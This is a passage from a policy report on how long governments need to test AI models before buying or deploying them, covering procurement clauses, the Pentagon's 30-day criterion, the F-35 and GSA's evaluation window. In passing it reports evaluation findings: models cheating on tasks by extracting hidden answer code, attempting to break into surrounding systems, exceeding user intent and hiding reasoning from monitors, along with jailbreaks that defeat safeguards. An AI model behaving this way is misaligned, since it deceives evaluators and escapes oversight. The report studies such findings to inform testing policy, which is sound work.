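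This could help the Pentagon a great deal, because the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department, decides which models the framework covers. However, the order concerns advanced cyber capabilities, and it provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention the officials who buy AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers, which also cover biological and chemical risks. Outsiders cannot tell how the framework works in practice. The administration finalized it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still found it unclear which models the framework covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to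 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. A contracting officer who needs early access should therefore ask for it in the contract.

### Fast tests and slow ones

Computers can run some tests in hours. In an automated benchmark, software sends the model a fixed set of questions and marks the answers, so adding machines shortens the run. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. On 10,000 chips, that search would take about three days.

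OpenAI also uses a fast test that a government buyer could copy. The new model rewrites the final reply in past conversations with the old model, and OpenAI compares how often each model breaks the rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, OpenAI used this method to predict that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. If the benefits agency had kept last month's letters and was allowed to reuse them, it could run them through a successor model and see within a day or two where the new summaries differ from the old.

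Evaluation results can take much longer to interpret than to produce. METR (2026) ran its automated software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours with a very large margin of error. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A contract that set a pass mark on such a test would also have to specify how to score cheating. Otherwise, the parties could spend longer disputing the result than it took to run the test.

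Simple mistakes also take time to find. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, and on September 22 it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

Expert attack testing, often called red teaming, takes weeks for a different reason, which is the repeated cycle of attack, repair and new attack. Most of that time belongs under repair in the time budget. UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of their work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. After each round, OpenAI improved its safeguards and the testers attacked again. By launch, the company had worked to block each jailbreak the testers reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A two-day attack test is still worth having because it will show an agency how easily the model's safeguards fail, though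 it leaves no time to improve them.

Evaluators sometimes have to invent a test, and that work is hard to speed up. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later, before the February 5 launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop. A government team can prepare most of its tests before a model arrives, but it can't prepare a test for behaviour it first sees in that model.

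Trials with human users are slow because each person can handle only a limited number of cases a day. Suppose the benefits agency wants to know how often a wrong summary leads a caseworker to a wrong decision. If no such error appears in *n* cases, the true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95 per cent confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the agency needs 3,000 cases without an error. Ten caseworkers who each handle 30 letters a day would take ten working days, and someone has to train them first and check their decisions afterwards. A computer could summarise the same 3,000 letters in an afternoon, but this would not show whether caseworkers notice the mistakes.

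Finally, soldiers may use a model on a classified network, connected to other software, or on a device without a connection. Evaluators can test that configuration only once it exists, so they have to do this work between installation and the deadline. The illustrative budget leaves 16 days for it if nothing fails, with or without early access to the model. According to Courtney, testing is also delayed when one service takes over a model from another and its testers label their data differently, because they must reformat the data before they can start.

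### Which of the supplier's results a buyer can reuse

An agency can save days by relying on tests that the supplier or an outside group has already done. This works best for tests of the model's own capabilities. If specialists have found that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended target, a benefits agency that is getting the same version gains little by repeating their tests.

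Results about safeguards carry over less well from one version to another because they depend on the configuration. OpenAI offers vetted cyber defenders a less restricted form of Astra called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of writing working code to exploit a known weakness, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. A buyer of one version would learn almost nothing about its own risk from the other's score. Military versions may differ in the same way.

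A model's safeguards can depend on how an agency connects to it. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside the user's instructions and can pause a conversation automatically, but it does not use this monitor on one of its older programming interfaces, and it cannot always pause conversations on another. An agency should ask which interface the supplier tested and name the same one in the contract.

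No supplier can test how well the model does the agency's own work, with the agency's documents and staff. The Pentagon also requires test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, which is another reason for a separate test there.

Outside evaluations are more credible than a supplier's own, but the published versions have limits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. A government buyer has more bargaining power than an ordinary reader and can ask for the full report, though on the commercial route the supplier may refuse.

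Reusing evaluations within the government could save time too. Courtney gives the example of a model that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted the model for ship turbines, it would run a separate evaluation and would not have to read the Air Force's. The assessment framework Congress has ordered may help, but Courtney expects it only by June 2027.

### Whether 30 days is too short

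The Department of War memorandum justifies the 30-day criterion on the grounds that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." A critic can answer that, under the time budget, a single failed test leaves six days for evaluation, or can point to the standard of 20 business days. Supporters of the criterion have several replies, and some are good.

One reply is that the deadline is counted from public release, so testing can begin earlier. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release, and a buyer with the same access would have had 58 days in total. But such access has mostly depended on the developer's goodwill. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". A purchasing criterion that also gave credit for early access would make this reply much stronger.

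The agency can also deploy the model in stages, starting with a small group and low-risk work and widening access as results come in. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company started with a small group of trusted partners on June 26 at the government's request. General release followed about two weeks later.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement reluctantly. Its chief executive told staff that it was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's public announcement objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. That complaint is fair when a government delays a product for every customer, but it has much less force when an agency phases in its own use, because nobody else has to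 wait.

The memorandum allows staged deployment because it sets no minimum number of users for day 30. Courtney proposes something similar, with fixed times for certifying models. A chatbot would go through automated checks in 72 hours, and a model for intelligence analysis or logistics that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by the others. Weapons and targeting models, where a mistake does the most harm, would get the most time because they would need a full assurance case.

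Staging can still miss rare faults. If 200 people each make ten requests a day for ten working days, the agency sees 20,000 requests. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 requests will probably appear about four times, but one that occurs once in 100,000 has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing at all, and will probably emerge only after the model has reached many more people. Staging also depends on the agency being willing to stop, and the Pentagon's usage-based funding gives programme leaders a reason to keep going.

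Supporters can also point to testing after deployment, since real use exposes faults that earlier tests miss. Giving the buyer an extra month before release would not solve every problem. METR worries that future models may learn to hide bad behaviour from the systems that monitor them, and it considers this impossible to check through traditional pre-deployment testing, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

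Testing after deployment works when the agency can undo the harm, as the benefits agency can by reopening a claim it wrongly refused. A commander cannot reverse a strike. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor for Astra may miss misaligned behaviour or intervene only after harmful actions have occurred. Someone also has to do the later testing. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's monthly progress reports concentrate on new systems rather than those already in use, and recommends automatic monitoring with quarterly reviews.

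The strongest argument against waiting is that the older model may be the more dangerous one. OpenAI's tests of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, support this. In a simulated exercise designed to elicit attempts to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task, Sol made such attempts in 56 per cent of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra made none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI designed those jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. An agency that kept using Sol while it tested Astra for three more months would have been using the model that did worse on both measures.

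But the release before that was less safe in some respects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although this remained rare, and that Sol was slightly worse at avoiding accidentally overwriting a user's data. Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Because a newer model can be safer in some respects and less safe in others, an agency should at least run the quick tests.

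On this evidence, 30 days is enough to evaluate an updated chatbot on a platform that is already authorized, if the agency has prepared its tests and can keep the old version when the new one fails a test. It is too short to evaluate a first use in targeting, a system that needs a new security authorization, or any use where the main risk is how people respond to the model. Early access helps with the first part of these longer evaluations, but user trials and tests in the final configuration must wait until the system is installed.

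### Launch dates and contract dates

Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest documented case of evaluators running out of time. The government bodies in the table also worked in short periods. In all these cases the relevant date was the developer's launch, and no agency was testing a product to decide whether to accept it. The cases show how a short window limits evaluators, but not that a contract date has cut a government evaluation short.

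Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a case. The Pentagon has redacted the testing terms of OpenAI's agreement, and the end dates of the 2025 prototype agreements were loose enough that OpenAI's moved by a year. To settle the matter, an agency would have to publish the dates its evaluators received a model and finished testing it, along with any tests they dropped, but it could withhold the results.

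## Tests that must be passed before acceptance or production

Defence buyers had to choose between meeting a deadline and completing a test long before they bought language models. Several defence contract terms and laws require a test or safety review before production or use, but nearly all were designed for hardware. An agency buying AI can borrow their wording, but few apply to AI purchases automatically. The F-35 fighter programme shows that a department can comply with such a rule and still lose most of its benefit.

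### First-article approval

A first article is an early unit that a supplier makes before producing the rest of an order. Two standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation make the rest of the order depend on the buyer's approval of that unit. The supplier tests the unit and reports the results under *52.209-3 First Article Approval-Contractor Testing* (2026), while the government runs the tests under *52.209-4 First Article Approval-Government Testing* (2026).

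Both clauses date from 1989. The Department of Energy (2026) has published the overhauled versions, which modernise the language but keep the same duties. The wording may change again because the proposed rules of September 2026 cover this part of the regulation. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) warns that the proposals as a whole go further than the deviation text.

Suppose the Army orders 500 cameras whose software recognises approaching drones, and decides to test them itself. The procedure is as follows:

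1. The supplier delivers, say, three cameras to a government laboratory within 60 days of signing. The contract must specify the tests and what the cameras have to achieve.
2. The contracting officer has, say, 45 days to approve, conditionally approve or disapprove them in writing. A conditional approval lists what the supplier still has to do, and a disapproval gives reasons.
3. After a disapproval, the government can ask for another first article. The supplier makes the necessary changes and pays for the additional tests, and the government again has 45 days to answer.
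4. A late or disapproved first article counts as a failure to deliver, so the government can use its remedies for default.

The clauses leave the length of both periods blank, and the regulation sets no minimum, so the contracting officer decides how long the government has to evaluate. If the supplier does the testing, it must announce the time and place in advance so that officials can watch, and the government's time to respond starts when it receives the test report.

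Government delay does not count as approval, so the test requirement still applies. If the Army takes 75 days over the cameras, it is 30 days late, and the supplier can ask in writing for a later delivery date, a higher price or both. The contracting officer must then make a fair adjustment. These terms protect the buyer better than the commercial clause for hourly work, which presumes acceptance after 60 days.

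The clauses also discourage the supplier from starting production early, because until approval it buys materials and makes units at its own risk. It cannot count those costs towards progress payments, which cover work under way, or recover them if the government ends the contract for convenience. If the delivery schedule leaves no time to wait, the officer can use a variant called Alternate II, which authorizes some production before approval and lets the supplier charge for it. If the test then shows that the cameras do not meet the contract, the supplier must correct or replace all those it has made, at no extra charge.

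Under another rule, a solicitation can allow earlier delivery from a supplier whose product needs no new test, but the agency may not consider the earlier date when choosing the winner. Suppliers that still need the test are therefore not put at a disadvantage by the time it takes. The 30-day model criterion does the opposite by favouring the supplier that enables faster deployment.

Most AI purchases fall under exceptions to first-article approval. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.3* (2026), agencies normally do not require this approval for research or development, or for products normally sold in the commercial market. The overhauled Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps both exceptions. The first covers an AI prototype, and the second covers a chatbot subscription. The commercial exception makes sense for a truck that thousands of customers have driven on ordinary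 roads, but it makes less sense for a language model that a government wants to use on intelligence reports. Other customers' experience with the model is weak evidence of how well it will do that work.

The word "normally" leaves some discretion, but an officer on the commercial route would still need permission to add the clause. Negotiators of an other transaction agreement could simply copy the clause.

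The rules are ambiguous about updates. The government may waive the test if the supplier has already delivered "identical or similar" supplies and the government accepted them, and a company could argue that a successor model is similar to the one before. However, the same subpart lists changes in processes or specifications since the last purchase as a reason to test, which better fits a retrained model because its behaviour can differ in ways that nobody intended. More fundamentally, the Army can learn about the other 499 cameras by testing the first because they are copies of it, but an agency learns much less about the fifth version of a hosted model by testing the first. A contract would therefore have to treat each successor as a new first article.

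Agencies can also set a qualification requirement, which means a product must pass a test before its supplier can win the contract. The agency can keep a list of products that have passed. The head of the agency must first justify the requirement in writing, estimate what testing will cost suppliers and choose the least restrictive version that meets the need. If a manufacturer later changes its product enough to put the old result in doubt, the agency must re-examine the product.

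Unlike the rules on first articles, this part of the regulation has no exception for commercial products, so a list of qualified language models seems possible in principle, although the commercial rules would prevail in any conflict. The drawback is that an agency would have to re-examine the list every few months. It also need not delay an award for a supplier whose test is unfinished, so a company could lose a contract because the testers had not reached its newest model.

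### Operational testing before full-rate production

The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production until the Pentagon completes initial operational testing, in which ordinary military users try the weapon under realistic conditions. The Code defines low-rate initial production as the minimum quantity needed to supply units for those tests, establish a production base and increase output in an orderly way. If the Pentagon plans to build more than 10 per cent of the total at this stage, it must report its reasons. A related provision requires realistic tests of whether certain systems survive attack, and whether munitions and missiles are lethal enough, before they go beyond low-rate initial production.

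The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of those that buy weapons, approves the test plan and then reports to the secretary and Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a summary of the statute, explains that contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and that computer models, simulations or document analysis are not enough by themselves. A supplier's benchmark scores would not satisfy this statute if it covered language models.

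But the statute requires only that the Pentagon complete the test, not that the weapon pass it. A secretary can read a report that a missile is ineffective and order full production anyway. Congress receives the report before that decision, so lawmakers will know if the department overrules its testers. This puts some pressure on the department, but it is a weaker safeguard than a contract term that stops payment after a failure.

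The rule applies to few AI purchases. It covers only major programmes that buy weapon systems, and a programme counts as major only if it is expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars for development or billions for procurement. The July 2025 agreements with AI companies are not covered because they were for general-purpose prototypes, not weapon systems, and were worth at most $200 million each, which is below the cost threshold.

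Large software projects can also fall outside the statutory bar. Congress created a separate route for software in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, and programmes on that route do not count as major programmes by default, whatever they cost. Hegseth made it the preferred route for software development in March 2025. Teams on it still test their software, often more frequently than weapon makers do, but the bar applies only if a senior official decides it should.

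Software also has no production rate. Giving a model to the three-millionth user takes about as much effort as giving it to the second, so the nearest equivalent of low-rate production is a limit on the number of users, which an agency could write into a contract. For a platform like GenAI.mil, with three million potential users, a 10 per cent limit would let 300,000 people use a new tool during the operational test. That is still many people, and the limit should be far lower for a riskier tool.

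### Hazard analyses and safety cases

A test covers only a sample of a system's behaviour. Military buyers of aircraft, vehicles and munitions also require the supplier to identify in advance how the system could hurt someone.

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, describes tasks such as a preliminary hazard list, an analysis of each subsystem and a final safety assessment report. The supplier rates each hazard by severity and probability. A sufficiently senior official must accept the remaining risk before people are exposed to it, and the highest risks go to a military service's top acquisition official. The contract lists the reports as deliverables with due dates, so the government can treat a missing analysis as an undelivered item. If the contract cites the standard without naming any tasks, only the standard's general requirements are binding, so the programme office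 has to name any particular analysis it wants.

The standard rates software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. At the most demanding level, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code as well as testing it. Reading the code works poorly for a language model because its behaviour comes mainly from billions of numerical weights, and no line in them corresponds to a rule like "do not fire". Software that only gives information to a human operator gets a less demanding level. That level would cover much military use of language models, including uses where a tired officer accepts whatever the model suggests.

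The standard also defines harm narrowly, counting as a mishap only unintended death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, a model that leads caseworkers to refuse lawful claims causes no mishap, and one that fabricates intelligence causes a mishap only if someone can trace a death or physical damage to the fabrication.

When a British defence contract applies Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor must produce a safety case that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The supplier has to explain why its tests are sufficient, and the buyer can reject the reasoning even if the system passed every test. This suits AI better than a fixed list of analyses, since there is no agreement yet on what such a list should contain. But the safety case holds only for the stated use. One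 written for a model that plans supply convoys would not cover the same model planning air strikes, and switching to a successor model could undermine the evidence for both uses.

A safety case also works only if the buyer reads it critically. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, but its military customer accepted the work as finished. A payment milestone that required only delivery of the safety case would have been met.

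### The review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, adds a senior review for certain weapons that can select and engage targets on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three officials must approve such a system before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

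Unlike most of these rules, the 2023 text deals directly with updates. After a change to the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work, and a substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can require a new senior review. If applied strictly, these requirements would prevent a supplier from quietly replacing the model inside an autonomous weapon.

How often officials use the review is uncertain. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement implying that no system had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous.

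The directive's future is also uncertain. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A contract that relies on the directive should therefore name the version it means or copy the testing duties into its own text. Otherwise the supplier's obligations could shrink when the Pentagon revises the directive.

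Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Annual review could improve safety if it added tests for new kinds of failure, but it also gives officials who want faster fielding a yearly chance to remove existing tests.

Whether the 2023 directive applies depends on what counts as a weapon system. A language model that ranks targets for a human commander may influence who dies, but it does not itself engage anyone. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing definitions. The practical answer for a contracting officer is to require tests for targeting software whether or not the directive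 classes it as a weapon.

### Test guidance for AI and the new assessment duties

The Pentagon has also written rules specifically for AI. Its Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a February 2025 guidebook advises on developmental testing, the engineering tests that come earlier. Both respond to differences between AI and older equipment. A learning system can fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person, so testers need data that represent the conditions of use and need to test the system and its operators together.

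Officials must follow the manual unless the board that can waive testing rules lifts a requirement. The guidebook is only advisory. Neither document by itself binds a supplier or stops a payment.

In section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create a team by June 1, 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. The team must develop a department-wide assessment framework by June 1, 2027, covering matters such as performance, testing procedures and security. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

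These dates are late for the existing agreements. The framework is due about six weeks before the July 14, 2027 end date recorded for Anthropic and AIQ Phase, and the assessments are due almost six months after that end date. By then the Pentagon may have moved the prototypes into production or bought something else. The section also makes the department responsible for the assessments, but does not make an assessment a condition of award, acceptance or payment. An agency negotiating an extension in 2027 could close this gap by requiring the supplier to cooperate with the assessment and withholding part of the price until the team finishes it.

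The fiscal 2027 act has not added any requirements yet. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is still a bill.

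### When the dates won: the F-35

The best-documented case of production starting before testing was finished is the F-35, a fighter Lockheed Martin builds for three US services and many allies. The Pentagon began buying production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely started. Planners expected this overlap, called concurrency, to be safe because computer models would predict most problems.

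GAO calculated in 2013 that the Pentagon would buy 289 F-35s for $57.8 billion before developmental flight testing ended, as planned, in 2017. Each fault that testers found meant changing the design and modifying aircraft the government already owned. The programme expected this rework to cost $1.7 billion over ten years of production. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, had called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012.

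The statute on operational testing, which bars full-rate production until initial operational testing is complete, was in force throughout the F-35 program. The Pentagon complied with it, approving full-rate production in March 2024, after initial operational testing finally ended in September 2023. But by then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under "low-rate" production, which had exceeded 140 a year, so the bar could prevent little.

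An AI prototype that spreads through amendments before anyone calls it "production" could escape a test in the same way.

Concurrency, or starting production before testing is finished, has a rational defence. If the F-35 programme had waited for every test, pilots would have flown older aircraft for longer and the production line would have sat idle, which is also expensive. Some overlap is probably right in most programmes, but the F-35's planners relied too heavily on simulations before flight tests had shown whether the design worked.

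The $1.7 billion figure does not apply to software. Fixing an F-35 can mean taking it apart, while a supplier can correct a hosted model once and give every user the new version within minutes. On cost alone, a government can afford much more overlap with software than with aircraft. But the correction does not undo decisions staff have already made on the model's advice, so a better estimate of the cost of early use would count the decisions the agency has to reopen.

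In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s with an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 because the upgrade's software was not ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the jets and parked the finished ones. A year later, the Pentagon began accepting them with an interim version of the software that was good enough for training but not combat. It withheld about $5 million per aircraft until Lockheed Martin delivered the full capability.

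A buyer can refuse even a very expensive product over its software, and can keep some leverage after accepting it. But $5 million is only about 6 per cent of the price of a jet that costs at least $80 million. GAO reported in 2025 that Lockheed Martin had delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. GAO also found that the company had been able to deliver up to 60 days late and still earn part of the incentive fee for on-time delivery.

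The lesson for a government buying AI is fairly modest. Holding back money helps only if the amount is large enough to change the supplier's plans and the contract does not pay part of it back through a separate bonus. The F-35 case is also weak evidence of how a supplier of hosted AI would react. Lockheed Martin had jets on the runway that were nearly finished, and it depended on the Pentagon's orders. A company with hundreds of millions of commercial users might prefer to give up the government's final payment.

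### Whether testing causes the delay

In 2011, the Pentagon's operational test office examined whether testing slows programmes down, as officials who want to shorten it often say. It looked at 67 programmes with serious delays or cost growth. In 56 of them, tests had revealed problems with the system's performance. Difficulties in carrying out the tests, such as an unavailable test range, had contributed to the delay in only eight. A later update with more programmes came to the same conclusion.

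The distinction matters because in both cases a programme manager sees a test take place and the date move. If a radar fails to detect targets in a trial and needs nine months of redesign, the radar caused the delay. Cancelling the trial would have kept the date but given the crew a radar they could not rely on. They would have found the fault themselves, perhaps in combat, and the radar would still have needed nine months of redesign.

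The office's findings call for caution because it was judging its own work. It also chose programmes already in trouble and counted several causes for many of them, so its figures do not show how much time testing takes in a programme that goes well. A study of big delays will also miss the smaller burden of preparing plans and waiting for officials to approve them.

The finding is even weaker for AI, where schedules are much shorter. Two months of testing hardly affect a fighter that takes 20 years to develop, but a two-week test takes up almost half of a 30-day deadline even if it finds nothing wrong. The study is good evidence that removing tests will not remove faults, but poor evidence that testing a language model adds little delay.

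### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that had produced these studies from 94 staff (82 civilians and 12 military personnel) to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

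Trimming an office like this could reduce duplication with the military services' own test agencies, whose plans it reviews, and might let the remaining staff concentrate on the weapons where their independence is most useful. But the office is valuable largely because it is outside the services. A service that has promised Congress a delivery date is under pressure to read a mixed result favourably, and an outside reviewer can object without risking the service's programme or budget.

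The reorganization left all of the office's legal duties in place. The director must still approve test plans and report to Congress before a major weapon goes into full production. The office oversaw about 250 programmes at the time, so the workload rose from fewer than three programmes per employee to more than five, not counting the lost contractors. Work that the statute does not require is likely to suffer first, and that includes most work on AI, because so few AI purchases are major weapon programmes.

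Outsiders can see when a report is late, but they will find it hard to tell whether the cuts have affected the quality of testing, because reports don't include faults that nobody looked for. The Pentagon signed its agreements with the four AI companies less than two months after the cuts. It had an operational testing manual for AI by then, but the office responsible for the manual had lost half its staff.

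## The US federal clause on language models: evaluation windows, change notices and government tests

The test requirements for weapons suit language models poorly because they are meant for products that don't change after passing. The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a standard clause for language models, 552.239-7001, that covers model changes during a contract. It gives agencies time to evaluate a successor model before the old one is withdrawn, notice of harmful changes, and a right to run their own tests. It does not make payment or use depend on any test result.

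### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but most of the dispute concerned the version it released on March 6, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA planned to add that draft to its schedule contracts. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed the change and extended the comment period to April 3 after suppliers objected.

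On June 17, GSA published a revised draft limited to large language models. The official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3 and left open whether GSA would use a deviation or formal rulemaking. GSA started with a class deviation. It announced the final text on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington.

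Contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA announced it, and they may add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to K. Sophie Will's FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation, which would involve another round of public comment. For contracts under GSA's regulation, the deviation gives officers on the commercial route the permission they would otherwise need to add a clause on model testing.

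### Which purchases it covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agent or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It would cover the benefits agency's tool for summarising letters, but not software that scores claims for fraud risk without a language model. By contrast, the March draft applied to every kind of AI. The final clause also does not apply if the supplier uses a language model only in its own internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

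According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), the June draft exempted language models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The final version expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The change matters because many officials will first use a language model through a new button in existing software that their agency may never have thought of as AI.

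GSA intends the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the schedules. Wiley reports that GSA planned to add it to the schedules in a November 6 update. The clause does not apply to the Pentagon's other transaction agreements with AI companies, which GSA did not sign.

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting supplier policies, terms of service and click-through licences. This solves a problem with the standard commercial clause, which ranks a software licence above a test in the agency's specification. The March draft achieved the same result by treating the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, the highest-ranking part of the contract.

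### The evaluation window

Before a supplier discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology writer Law Zava (2026), reports that the overlap must last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft contained the same periods, and so did the June draft, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

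The overlap between the old and new models is at least as useful as the number of days. The benefits agency can send the same letters to both models and compare the summaries while staff keep working with the old one. If someone reports a fault in an earlier summary, the agency can still reproduce it.

The supplier only has to make reasonable efforts to provide the evaluation window, so it can fail to provide it without breaching the contract. If a supplier short of chips switched off the old model after ten days, the agency would have to argue that a reasonable company would have found more computing capacity or delayed the change. Zava therefore does not treat the window as a guarantee of access.

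It is also unclear which versions count as major. The March draft defined neither "major" nor "minor", and Wiley's list of new definitions in the final clause doesn't include them. Suppliers number their models as they like. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the numbering makes the change look minor. An agency can avoid disputes over the term by stating in its order that any retrained model counts as a major version.

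The window also gives the agency no veto. If its testers find on day 29 that the successor is unsafe, the supplier can still withdraw the old model on day 31. The agency can refuse to use the successor, but then it has no model. A stronger term would require the supplier to keep the old model running until the agency accepted the new one, perhaps with a cut-off after 90 days so that the supplier did not have to maintain it forever.

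### One replacement, with and without a reseller

On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Zava uses these dates to show how much it matters who controls the retirement. Suppose an agency was using Sonnet 4.5 under a contract that already contained GSA's clause, and the change counted as a major version.

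If the agency had bought the model directly from its developer, the developer would have had to offer Sonnet 5.5 by October 31 to provide 30 days of overlap. If Sonnet 5.5 was available to the agency on the day of the announcement, the overlap would have been 61 days.

The 30-day minimum window included only 18 working days, because October 31 was a Saturday and November had two federal holidays on weekdays. The user trial described earlier, in which ten caseworkers check 3,000 letters, takes ten working days, so it would have fitted, with eight left for training and repairs. A 15-day window for a minor version would have contained nine working days, too few for the trial alone.

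Many agencies buy through a reseller or an integrator, a company that builds another developer's model into its own product. The clause has a weaker rule for contractors that do not control the retirement date. They must tell the agency within five business days of receiving the developer's notice, and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In this case, the contractor would have had until October 7 to tell the agency. If it needed six weeks from the announcement to build Sonnet 5.5 into its product, the agency would have received the new model on November 11 and had both models for 19 days. If it needed nine weeks, the new model would have arrived on December 2, two days after the old one stopped working.

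| | Bought from the developer | Bought from a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Developer announces retirement | September 30 | September 30 |
| Agency must hear of it | by October 31, when access is due | by October 7 |
| Agency must get the successor | by October 31 | as soon as it becomes available |
| Old model stops | November 30 | November 30 |
| Minimum overlap | 30 days, subject to reasonable efforts | none fixed |

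A reseller can't keep a model running after its developer has switched it off, so a fixed 30-day duty would have made resellers promise something they don't control. But an untested model poses the same risk to the agency whether it buys from the developer or a reseller. The agency could ask bidders to show how much notice their contracts with the developer guarantee, and favor bidders with longer notice periods.

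The agency also needs its testing tools to remain available throughout the change. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers use to test models, to shut down on the same date, November 30. An agency that had built its tests on that service would have had to rebuild them during the window.

### Two periods of 30 days

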